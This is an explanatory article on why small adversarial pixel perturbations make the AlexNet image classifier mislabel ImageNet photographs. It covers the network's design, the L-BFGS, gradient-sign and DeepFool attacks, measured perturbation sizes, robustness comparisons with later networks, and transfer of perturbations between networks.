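# Why small perturbations fool AlexNet on ImageNet: the properties of network and data they exploit

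## AlexNet, ImageNet and the meaning of an adversarial perturbation

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as ostriches and container ships. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and won the 2012 ImageNet competition with it, by a margin that led much of computer vision to adopt similar networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made AlexNet misclassify photographs by changing the pixel values so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. Such a change is usually called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since proposed several explanations of what these perturbations exploit in the network or its training photographs.

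### From pixels to 1,000 scores

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with about 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, and it uses only a few kinds of operation.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and moves on to the next patch. The result is a map of how strongly each patch matches the filter. A rectified linear unit then replaces every negative value in the map with zero. Max pooling shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 3 x 3 window. Contrast normalisation also follows the first two convolutional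 layers. It divides each value by a quantity that grows with the values of neighbouring filters at the same position, so a strong response in one filter damps those beside it. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

Take a photograph of a container ship. Software scales it so that its shorter side is 256 pixels long and cuts out a square of 227 x 227 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 227 x 227 x 3 = 154,587 input values. (The 2012 paper prints 224 rather than 227, but filters 11 pixels wide that move 4 pixels at a time fit a whole number of times into 227 and not into 224.) The values then pass through these stages:

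| Stage | Output | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 227 x 227 x 3 | 154,587 |
| Convolution 1: 96 filters of 11 x 11, in steps of 4 | 55 x 55 x 96 | 290,400 |
| Normalisation and pooling | 27 x 27 x 96 | 69,984 |
| Convolution 2: 256 filters of 5 x 5 | 27 x 27 x 256 | 186,624 |
| Normalisation and pooling | 13 x 13 x 256 | 43,264 |
| Convolution 3: 384 filters of 3 x 3 | 13 x 13 x 384 | 64,896 |
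| Convolution 4: 384 filters of 3 x 3 | 13 x 13 x 384 | 64,896 |
| Convolution 5: 256 filters of 3 x 3 | 13 x 13 x 256 | 43,264 |
| Pooling | 6 x 6 x 256 | 9,216 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last 1,000 values are the logits, one score per category. A final softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order, so the predicted label is the category with the highest logit. If the logit for "container ship" is the highest, the network has classified the photograph correctly, and an attack needs to lift only one other logit above it.

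Most of the parameters are in the fully connected layers at the end of this chain. The first of these layers alone has 9,216 x 4,096 weights, or nearly 38 million. In *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, Krizhevsky (2014) estimated that the fully connected layers in such networks hold about 95% of the parameters but account for only 5 to 10% of the computation.

### The ImageNet task

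ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, arranged by the nouns in WordNet, an English lexical database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 2012 competition used a fixed part of the collection, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in 1,000 categories. Each category had between 732 and 1,300 training images. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid online workers checked whether each one showed the intended object. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

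Each image has a single label, even if it shows several objects, so a network that predicts "table" for a photograph labelled "banana" may be naming an object that is in the picture. To allow for this, the organisers let each entry name five categories per image and counted an error only when none of them matched the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which one of the five matches. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's highest-scoring category. Attack papers mostly use the top-1 label, since that is what a perturbation is meant to change.

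The choice of categories matters for judging attacks. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Russakovsky and colleagues point out that confusing two breeds is less harmful than confusing a dog with a container ship, and for a time they scored entries by how far apart the right and wrong answers were in the WordNet hierarchy. An attack that changes the answer from one terrier breed to another has a much smaller effect than one that changes it from a ship to an ostrich, although both count as a changed label.

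*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) cites an estimate of 5.1% for human top-5 error, based on 1,500 test images. Two common causes of human error were fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and not knowing that a category was on the list. Networks got below this figure in 2015, and by 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning entry's error was 2.25%. All these scores are averages over unaltered photographs, so they don't measure how a network handles images very close to those photographs, such as adversarial examples.

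### Which AlexNet?

Several networks are called AlexNet. Krizhevsky and colleagues split the 2012 original across two graphics cards because neither had enough memory for the whole network. Their competition entry had a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and another entry that used extra training images reached 15.3%. The team got the 15.3% figure by averaging the predictions of seven networks, and a single AlexNet has a higher error rate, though people often quote 15.3% as AlexNet's.

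Most attack papers used copies of AlexNet that anyone could download. BAIR, the Berkeley laboratory behind the Caffe software library, distributes two. It describes one as following the 2012 paper "almost exactly" and the other, CaffeNet, as a "minor variation". Both leave out one step of the original training, random changes to the lighting of the training photographs. For the closer copy, BAIR also had to start some of the network's constants at 0.1 instead of 1, because otherwise training made no progress. CaffeNet pools before it normalises, while the original network normalises first. In a definition file from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, for a CaffeNet trained on photographs of places, the filters of the second convolutional layer still form two groups that each read only half of the first layer's output, a remnant of the original network's split across two graphics cards.

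The version in torchvision, PyTorch's image package, is based instead on Krizhevsky's 2014 note, which joined the network's two halves into one "tower" and changed the number of filters to 64, 192, 384, 384 and 256. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet* differs from the note in having 256 filters in the fourth layer instead of 384, and it has no contrast normalisation. It takes images of 224 x 224 pixels (150,528 values) and pads the edges with zeros so that the first map still measures 55 x 55.

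| Version | Convolutional filters | Contrast normalisation | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe's closer copy | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 | before pooling | 57.1% | 80.2% |
| CaffeNet | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 | after pooling | 57.4% | 80.4% |
| torchvision | 64, 192, 384, 256, 256 | none | 56.5% | 79.1% |

These accuracies were measured on one central crop of each validation image. *ImageNet pre-trained models with batch normalization* (2016) offers another variant of AlexNet, which uses a different kind of normalisation and also outperforms earlier models of the same architecture.

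On ordinary photographs, the three versions in the table differ by at most one percentage point in top-1 accuracy and 1.3 points in top-5. They may still not be equally easy to attack, because an attack uses the exact weights of one network, and two networks that agree on nearly all photographs can respond differently to a small change in a photograph.

### Measuring a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label while a person would still give the original one. Checking how people would label thousands of images is awkward, so papers usually report the size of the change as a number and treat a small value as a sign that people would ignore the change.

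There is more than one way to measure size. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Szegedy and colleagues reported a third measure, the distortion:

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image, and n is the number of values in each, with every value on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is the L2 norm of x′ − x divided by √n. An AlexNet input has 154,587 values, so √n is about 393.

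The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank two perturbations in opposite ways. Suppose one perturbation changes every value in the photograph by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Its L-infinity norm is 0.004 and its L2 norm is 1.54. Suppose another changes only one value, from 0 to 1. Its L-infinity norm is 255 times as large, at 1, but its L2 norm is smaller, also at 1. A claim that one attack needs a smaller change than another therefore means little without the norm. The scale matters too, because some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and an L-infinity norm of 10 on the first scale is 0.039 on the second.

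Most attacks use the input gradient to find a perturbation. Training computes how the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) would change with each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attack holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss, or one of the logits, would change with each pixel value. This gradient is a list of 154,587 slopes that give the direction in pixel space along which the loss or logit rises fastest. For a small enough perturbation r, the change in a logit is close to the sum, over all pixel values, of the slope times the matching entry of r. Small changes to the pixel values, with the right signs, can therefore all push the logit in the same direction.

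A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote theirs as an optimisation problem. For an image x and a target label l, they sought the r with the smallest L2 norm such that the network labels x + r as l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong labels, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one, and on ImageNet it may well change the label to a similar category.

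The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes under the perturbation. It differs from the fall in accuracy because CaffeNet misclassifies about 43% of unperturbed validation images, and changing one wrong label to another raises the fooling rate without changing accuracy. Transfer is the success of a perturbation computed on one network against another. A paper may count any error by the second network as success, or only the same wrong label that the first network gave.

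### Noise, corruption and unrecognisable images

Random noise also changes every pixel a little, but it isn't fitted to the network and does far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two using networks trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, rather than AlexNet. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 caused errors on all the training images, while random noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused none. In a further test, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The network in this experiment was vulnerable to particular directions of change, which random noise almost never follows.

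Ordinary corruption, such as blur, fog, poor lighting or heavy compression, has structure and can greatly reduce accuracy. Unlike an adversarial perturbation, it arises independently of the network's weights, and a person can usually see it. A network that copes well with fog may still fail under an adversarial perturbation.

A network can also give a label with high confidence to an image in which a person recognises nothing. This is the reverse of an adversarial example as defined above, where the person's answer is clear and stays the same.

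### What could a perturbation exploit?

One possible cause of this weakness is the form of the function that AlexNet computes. Its layers are mostly weighted sums over many inputs, so many tiny changes may add up to a large change in the logits. If this is the main cause, other networks built from such sums should have the same weakness, whatever photographs they were trained on.

Another is the training data. Training strengthens the network's response to any pattern that helps predict the labels of 1.28 million photographs, whether or not people use that pattern or can see it. A perturbation might change such patterns without changing the ones people rely on. If so, networks of different designs should share weaknesses when they have learned from similar photographs.

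The cause may also lie in how the network arranges its features. A layer with 4,096 values may have to represent more than 4,096 features, which is possible only if some of them overlap. Changing one feature would then also change the readings of others. If so, a network with more values per feature should be harder to fool, even when trained on the same data.

These answers can all be partly true. The network learns its weights from the data, so a pattern that predicts labels in the photographs also becomes a direction in which the network's output changes steeply, and the feature that responds to it may overlap with others. Evidence for one answer is therefore seldom evidence against the rest. The most helpful experiments change one of the three factors and hold the others fixed, but researchers have run many of these on networks smaller or newer than AlexNet, so their results may not hold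 for AlexNet.

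## How small a change makes AlexNet misclassify an image

The size of the smallest perturbation that fools AlexNet on a photograph is the distance from that photograph to the nearest decision boundary, where the network's two highest-scoring categories tie. This distance is too hard to compute exactly for a network of AlexNet's size, so researchers run an attack that searches for a small perturbation and report the size of the one it finds. A better attack might find a smaller one, so every published figure is an upper limit on the distance and depends on the attack as well as the network.

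### The 2013 attack, step by step

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest perturbation r for which the network labels x + r with a chosen wrong label l. The label itself is a poor guide for such a search. It stays the same while r grows and then changes all at once, so it gives no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

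The loss is the training loss, computed for the wrong label l instead of the right one. If l is "ostrich", the loss falls as the network gives "ostrich" a higher probability. The other term grows with the size of the perturbation, and the penalty weight c sets how much this term counts relative to the loss.

The attack on one photograph then runs as follows:

1. Pick a value of c and compute the gradient of the whole sum with respect to every pixel value.
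2. Adjust r with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses the gradients of recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. The box-constrained version keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so that x + r is still a valid image.
3. When the sum stops falling, check whether the network labels x + r as l.
4. Change c and start again. This is the line search.

When c is large, the best r is too small to change the label, but lowering c lets r grow until the network classifies the image as "ostrich". The smallest successful perturbation should therefore come from the largest c that still produces the wrong label. (The 2013 paper describes a search for the minimum c, which looks like a mistake, since c multiplies the size of r.) The method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley. AlexNet's loss has many valleys, and L-BFGS may settle in one that is not the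 lowest.

Szegedy and colleagues ran this attack on AlexNet with randomly chosen photographs and did not select among the results. AlexNet labelled every adversarial example in their figure "ostrich". The figure shows the perturbations magnified ten times. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508.

That is a typical change of about 1.7 levels per input value on the usual scale of 255 grey levels, or an L2 norm of about 2.6 across all 154,587 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Both conversions assume that the distortion formula, which the paper gives only for its MNIST experiments, also applies to AlexNet.

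The distortion on the paper's MNIST network was 0.058, about nine times as large as on AlexNet. The MNIST perturbations still had a smaller L2 norm, about 1.6, because an MNIST image has only 784 values. AlexNet's perturbations are larger in total but spread over almost 200 times as many values, so each change is harder to see.

### The gradient-sign attack

L-BFGS needs many gradient computations per photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an attack that needs only one:

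r = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here y is the correct label and ε is the size of the change to each pixel value. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value up or down by ε. This raises the loss for the correct label, so the attack is untargeted. To target a particular wrong label, an attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the perturbation instead of adding it.

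The formula would be the best possible choice if the loss were linear in the pixel values. When each change is limited to ε, a weighted sum increases most if every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. AlexNet's loss is only roughly linear near a photograph, so a single step long enough to change the label may point in a poor direction. The well-known ImageNet example in the 2014 paper, with ε = 0.007, is an attack on GoogLeNet, a deeper network from 2014, not on AlexNet.

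Because the gradient-sign attack moves every value by the same amount, it is economical in the L-infinity norm and wasteful in the L2 norm.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, designed an attack that looks for the shortest way across a decision boundary. Their starting point is a linear classifier with two classes, which gives one label when f(x) = w·x + b is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is flat, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it runs at right angles to it:

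r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

For a linear classifier with score f(x) and weights w, the smallest change that brings an image to the decision boundary has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. A photograph is therefore easy to attack if its score is close to zero or if the score changes steeply with the pixel values.

AlexNet has 1,000 logits and curved boundaries, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and repeats the calculation. Let a be the original label and fₖ the logit of category k. For every other category k, the attack computes:

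- the gap between the two logits, gₖ = fₖ(x) − fₐ(x);
- the direction in which that gap closes fastest, wₖ = ∇fₖ(x) − ∇fₐ(x);
- the estimated distance to the boundary with k, |gₖ| / ‖wₖ‖.

The attack then steps to the boundary with the smallest estimated distance, adding |gₖ| · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖² to the image, where k is the category across that boundary. If the label hasn't changed, it computes new gradients at the new point and steps again. The final perturbation is the sum of the steps, enlarged by 2% to move the image just past the boundary. Most images needed fewer than three steps. Because the attack chooses the boundary that appears nearest at each step, it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

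Suppose AlexNet labels a photograph "container ship". The logit for "ocean liner" is 2 lower, and the gap closes by 10 per unit of the perturbation's L2 norm, so the estimated distance is 0.2. The logit for "ostrich" is 9 lower and the gap closes by 12 per unit, so the estimated distance is 0.75. DeepFool therefore perturbs the image toward "ocean liner". An attack that must produce the label "ostrich" needs a perturbation almost four times as large, and it must also make the "ostrich" logit exceed those of "ocean liner" and every other category.

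For this reason an untargeted attack usually needs a smaller perturbation than a targeted one. The standard form of DeepFool is untargeted only (*Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, 2016).

### The sizes that DeepFool found

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) ran DeepFool on AlexNet with 2,000 random ImageNet images. It changed AlexNet's label for every image. The perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 63.96, which is 0.24% of the images' mean norm of 26,798.72. They had first subtracted the average image from each photograph, which lowers the images' norm and so raises the percentage.

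Their norms are evidently for pixel values from 0 to 255. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the mean perturbation has a norm of 0.25, about a tenth of the 2.6 from the 2013 attack. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of target. The photographs and the copies of AlexNet also differed. The algorithm seems to matter little. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran both algorithms on four smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of very small colour photographs), the 2013 method's perturbations were only 4 to 30% larger than DeepFool's.

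DeepFool tested CaffeNet on ImageNet. The perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's norm, close to the figure for AlexNet. The CIFAR-10 networks needed 2 to 3% and the MNIST networks 11 to 20%, so CaffeNet was far easier to fool relative to the norm of its inputs.

| Network | Attack | Wrong label | Images | Average size found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (Szegedy and colleagues) | L-BFGS | chosen in advance | 64 | L2 norm about 2.6 |
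| AlexNet (Jetley and colleagues) | DeepFool | any | 2,000 | L2 norm about 0.25; 0.24% of image norm |
| CaffeNet (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | DeepFool | any | ImageNet validation images | 0.27% of image norm |

The size of the perturbation needed to change the classification varies widely between photographs. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) applied DeepFool to AlexNet and to VGG-19, a 19-layer network from 2014, using 20 images from each of 825 ImageNet categories, 16,500 in all. On both networks the average relative size of the perturbation was of the order of 0.001, in line with the other two measurements. The smallest was of the order of 10⁻⁸ on AlexNet and 10⁻⁷ on VGG-19. Images that need so little change presumably lie almost on a decision boundary.

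Images of the same category tended to need perturbations of similar relative size. Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that some categories are easier to attack than others, and suggested that shared properties such as common colours could be a reason. Part of the pattern may come from the measure, because relative size is the size of the perturbation divided by the norm of the image. A category of bright photographs therefore gets lower values than a category of dark ones, even if both need the same change in grey levels.

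They also added random perturbations of the same size as DeepFool's to the same images. For each perturbation, they divided the relative change in the network's output by the relative change in its input. On AlexNet, this ratio averaged about 102 for DeepFool's perturbations and less than 2 for the random ones. Most changes of that size barely affect AlexNet's output, as was also true of the MNIST network tested with noise.

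A perturbation that only just crosses a decision boundary is also easy to undo. When Jetley and colleagues shrank their adversarial examples from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarged them again before AlexNet classified them, the fooling rate fell from 100% to 32.75%. Making the perturbations five times as large raised the rate to 94.35%, though their norm was still only about 1% of the images' norm. An attacker who knows about the resizing can include it in the attack and find small perturbations again.

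Saving the adversarial example as an ordinary image file would also erase many of the changes, because such files store only whole grey levels and the mean norm of 63.96 amounts to a typical change of 0.16 levels per value. DeepFool's figures measure how close photographs lie to a decision boundary, and an attacker needs a somewhat larger perturbation in practice.

### Does every photograph have an invisible perturbation?

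Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could fool AlexNet and their other networks on every sample they tried, using adversarial examples that were hard to tell from the originals by eye. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, however, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) found that AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a VGG network still classified 10 to 20% of ImageNet validation images correctly, depending on the network, when the perturbation was at most slightly visible.

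Luo and colleagues set the limit of visibility by looking through a few hundred adversarial examples at different strengths. Gradient-sign perturbations became slightly visible at about 15 grey levels. For their version of the L-BFGS attack, the limit was an average change of about 15 levels per pixel or a largest change of about 100. The two limits differ because L-BFGS concentrated its changes on the object in the photograph, while the gradient-sign attack spread them evenly. Luo and colleagues called these values rough estimates that depend strongly on the image and the network.

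Their most exact figures are for perturbations of size 5.3, well below those limits (an average change for L-BFGS, a largest change for the gradient sign):

| AlexNet, top-5 accuracy | L-BFGS variant | Gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Perturbation of size 5.3 | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| As large as each image requires | 0.5% | 0% |

The last row resolves most of the conflict. If the perturbation's size may vary from image to image, AlexNet fails on practically every photograph, as Szegedy and colleagues found. The remaining dispute is whether the perturbation is invisible for the tenth or so of photographs that are hardest to make AlexNet misclassify.

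The two teams counted success differently. Luo and colleagues used the top-5 criterion, so their attack had to push the correct label below at least five others. If AlexNet labels an altered image of a container ship "ostrich" and ranks "container ship" second, the image counts as a success under the 2013 attack's criterion but not under theirs. However, their attack could end at any wrong labels, which is easier than reaching one chosen in advance.

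Luo and colleagues' attack was also weaker than the 2013 method it was modelled on. That method searches for a suitable penalty weight, while their version used a single weight of 10⁻⁶ for nearly all images and measured size by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. To test a given size, they scaled the perturbation they had already found. A pattern that works well for a change of one grey level may work poorly at ten, because the network's response is not linear over that range. This may be why the L-BFGS variant, which had already cut the accuracy of all three networks to between 11 and 17% at size 5.3, apparently gained little from going up to the visibility limit of 15. An attack that looked for the best perturbation at each size would probably have lowered accuracy further.

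Szegedy and colleagues set no numerical limit on visibility. Their figure of 0.006508, about 1.7 grey levels, is an average over 64 images, and a few of these may have needed a much larger change. The two papers together show that a change too small to notice is enough for most photographs. Neither establishes whether it is enough for all of them, and a visibility threshold based on looking at a few hundred pictures can't establish that either.

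### AlexNet against later networks

Later networks classify ordinary photographs much more accurately than AlexNet, but whether they are harder to fool depends on the attack. Two of the papers above also tested GoogLeNet:

| Attack and measure | AlexNet or CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | Harder to fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool: average relative size (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 0.27% | 0.19% | CaffeNet |
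| Gradient sign: relative size for 90% errors (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | 3.5% | 4.7% | GoogLeNet |
| L-BFGS variant: top-5 accuracy left at size 5.3 (Luo and colleagues) | 11.7% | 16.2% | GoogLeNet |
| Gradient sign: top-5 accuracy left at size 5.3 (Luo and colleagues) | 8.6% | 17.9% | GoogLeNet |

In Luo and colleagues' test, GoogLeNet starts from a higher accuracy than AlexNet, 87.4% against 78.4%, and also keeps a larger share of its correct answers when the images are perturbed.

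DeepFool's result deserves the most weight here. DeepFool found perturbations 13 times smaller than the gradient-sign attack did on CaffeNet and about 25 times smaller on GoogLeNet, so the gradient-sign figures are poor estimates of the distance to the decision boundary, especially for GoogLeNet. A likely reason is that GoogLeNet's gradient changes more quickly with distance from the original image, so a single long step misses more often. The gradient-sign attack also uses one ε for all images, large enough to reach 90% errors, so images that are easier to fool get larger perturbations than they need. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that imprecise attacks can lead to wrong conclusions about which network is more robust.

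A larger comparison also ranks AlexNet ahead of other networks in robustness. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017 using the same 1,000 validation images, excluding any that a network already misclassified. They aimed each attack at a random wrong label, and repeated the test with the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. The one-step gradient-sign attack produced the random target label in fewer than 3% of cases on every network, so they relied on two stronger attacks.

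One attack repeats the gradient-sign step many times with a fraction of ε each time, and a binary search finds the smallest ε that works. The other, named C&W after Carlini and Wagner, resembles the 2013 attack. It minimises the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a penalty equal to the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's. Both attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time on each network, so Su and colleagues could compare networks by the size of the perturbations.

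AlexNet, the second least accurate of the 18, needed the largest perturbations. NASNet, the most accurate, was the easiest to fool. For the repeated gradient-sign attack, Su and colleagues fitted this line, in which error is one minus top-1 accuracy:

L-infinity norm = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error)

On this line, AlexNet's error of 43.1% corresponds to a perturbation of about 0.038, or nearly 10 of 255 grey levels. NASNet's error of 17.3% corresponds to about 0.011, or 3 levels. Halving the error corresponds to a reduction of about 0.02 in the perturbation needed to cause a misclassification.

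Su and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the test on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so AlexNet's lead in robustness is not just an effect of testing it on the easier photographs that it can recognise. The trend also appeared in CLEVER scores, which are calculated without an attack and use the steepness of the network's function to estimate a lower bound on the perturbation needed for misclassification. On the line fitted to those scores, AlexNet's value is about twice NASNet's.

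The line is weaker evidence than the ranking because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six networks, those that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. Any set chosen this way shows robustness falling as accuracy rises, because the choice removes every exception. One exception, a small MobileNet (a type of network designed for phones), shows that low accuracy doesn't make a network robust. Its top-1 accuracy is 59.1%, only slightly above AlexNet's 56.9%, yet it was among the easiest to fool.

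The L2 results also understate the robustness of networks with larger inputs. To compare networks with different input sizes, Su and colleagues divided the L2 norm by the number of pixels, but for a given change per pixel, the norm grows only with the square root of that number. The L-infinity results don't have this problem, and they still rank AlexNet first.

Su and colleagues concluded that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than its number of parameters does, since networks in the same family were similarly robust at different sizes. Within three of the families, the deeper networks were slightly more robust in the L-infinity norm, so depth doesn't explain AlexNet's position.

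Batch normalisation may be part of the explanation. It rescales each feature by its mean and spread over a batch of training images. ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNets use it, while the original AlexNet has only contrast normalisation. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway and colleagues attributed part of the weakness of modern networks to batch normalisation. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that their experiments showed it speeds up training and sometimes improves accuracy, but reduces robustness to adversarial perturbations.

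This would fit the ranking of the 18 networks, but those networks differ in too many other ways for the ranking to test it. A cleaner experiment uses the same attack to measure the distance to the decision boundary in AlexNet with and without batch normalisation.

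## How far perturbations transfer between AlexNet and other networks

An attack on AlexNet computes a perturbation using AlexNet's weights and doesn't optimize it to fool other networks, but some perturbations fool them anyway. The source network is the one whose weights the attack uses, and the receiving network is the one that then classifies the perturbed image.

Two networks can differ in their initial random weights, their architecture, and their training images. Ideally an experiment would change only one of these at a time, but few have, and the best-controlled of them used networks much smaller than AlexNet.

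### The MNIST experiments of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues reported that a fairly large share of adversarial examples also fool networks with a different architecture or different training data. Their tables cover only small MNIST networks without convolutional layers. They gave no transfer rates for AlexNet and remarked only that their first qualitative experiments suggested convolutional networks might behave similarly.

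To test the effect of training data, they split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three networks. Two of them learned from the first half: a 100-100-10 network, with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, and a 123-456-10 network. The third was another 100-100-10 network, which learned from the second half. They then computed perturbations that made the first 100-100-10 network misclassify every test digit, and gave the perturbed digits to the other two networks. These are the error rates:

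| Change to the test digits | Distortion | 123-456-10, same training half | 100-100-10, other training half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| The same perturbations, enlarged | 0.1 | 98% | 43% |

At their original size, the perturbations hardly affected the twin network trained on different digit images. Its error rate rose to 5.9%, including about 2 points from mistakes it makes on unperturbed digits. Enlarging the perturbations by about 60% raised its error rate to 43%, while noise of equal size left it at 2.7%. The direction of the perturbations therefore also mattered to a network trained on entirely different images, but at their original size most were too small to cross its decision boundary.

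In this table, different training data reduced transfer more than a different architecture did. But in the opposite direction, enlarged perturbations from the network trained on the second half caused 27% errors on the other 100-100-10 network and 50% on the 123-456-10 network, even though the 123-456-10 network differed from the source in both architecture and data. Three networks are too few to rank the two factors. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because no two networks shared both architecture and training data.

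A second table in the 2013 paper, which compares six networks trained on the same digits, shows why transfer rates need to be compared with error rates on unperturbed images. A linear classifier with very strong weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, misclassified 21.1% of the digits perturbed to fool a 100-100-10 network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unperturbed digits. On a linear classifier with weak weight decay, the same perturbations raised the error rate from 6.7% to 28.9%.

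### Why size must be fixed first

Many attacks stop as soon as the source network mislabels the image. Some networks take larger perturbations to fool than others, and a larger perturbation is more likely to fool any network. Comparing transfer rates from these attacks therefore does not separate the effect of a perturbation's size from how well its direction works against the receiving network.

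Differences in perturbation size complicate comparisons of transfer among the six MNIST networks. Perturbations made for the linear classifier with very strong weight decay appear to transfer best, causing error rates of 34 to 76% on the other five networks. But their average distortion was 0.14, more than twice the 0.058 of those made for the 100-100-10 network.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured how perturbation size affects transfer on ImageNet. They tested GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three ResNets (networks of 50 to 152 layers with shortcuts that carry values past some layers), but not AlexNet. All five networks classified the 100 test photographs correctly before the attack, so ordinary errors don't inflate the results. The attack was untargeted, and perturbation size is the distortion on the scale from 0 to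 255.

| Change to the photographs | Size | Accuracy of the source | Accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbations | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% | 84 to 100% |
| Large perturbations | 22.5 to 23.8 | 0% | 5 to 39% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | not applicable | 67 to 86% |

The small perturbations are about the size of those in the 2013 attack on AlexNet, roughly 1.7 levels, and they rarely transferred between these five networks. The large ones transferred well and did far more harm than noise, but people could probably see them. Some photographs needed even larger changes. When Liu and colleagues moved each image along VGG-16's gradient until both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 mislabeled it, the hardest photograph needed a change of about 81 levels.

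Error rates rise with perturbation size on average, but on a single image a larger perturbation can fail where a smaller one succeeded. In one example, the team enlarged a perturbation step by step along VGG-16's gradient and checked ResNet-152's prediction at each step. The prediction soon became wrong, then correct again, and kept alternating, so the sizes that fooled ResNet-152 formed four separate ranges.

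Papers also calculate transfer rates differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) counts only adversarial examples that fooled the source network, while Su and colleagues also include those that failed to. Suppose an attack fools its source on 500 of 1,000 photographs, and 100 of those 500 also fool the receiving network. If none of the failures fool the receiving network, the transfer rate is 20% (100 of 500) by the first method and 10% (100 of 1,000) by the second.

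### AlexNet as source and as receiving network

Luo and colleagues compared AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a VGG network at fixed perturbation sizes. Each network lost the most accuracy to perturbations computed on itself. Without perturbations, the three networks had top-5 accuracies between 78 and 87%. Perturbations that were at most barely visible lowered a network's accuracy to 10 to 20% when they were computed on that network. When they were computed on another network, they lowered it to 40 to 60% in the worst case, depending on the receiving network.

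Perturbations computed for another network made a network misclassify many images it had classified correctly, but far fewer than perturbations computed for the network itself. Luo and colleagues noted that this gap was wider than in the earlier MNIST results, and suggested that networks trained on ImageNet differ more from one another than networks trained on MNIST do.

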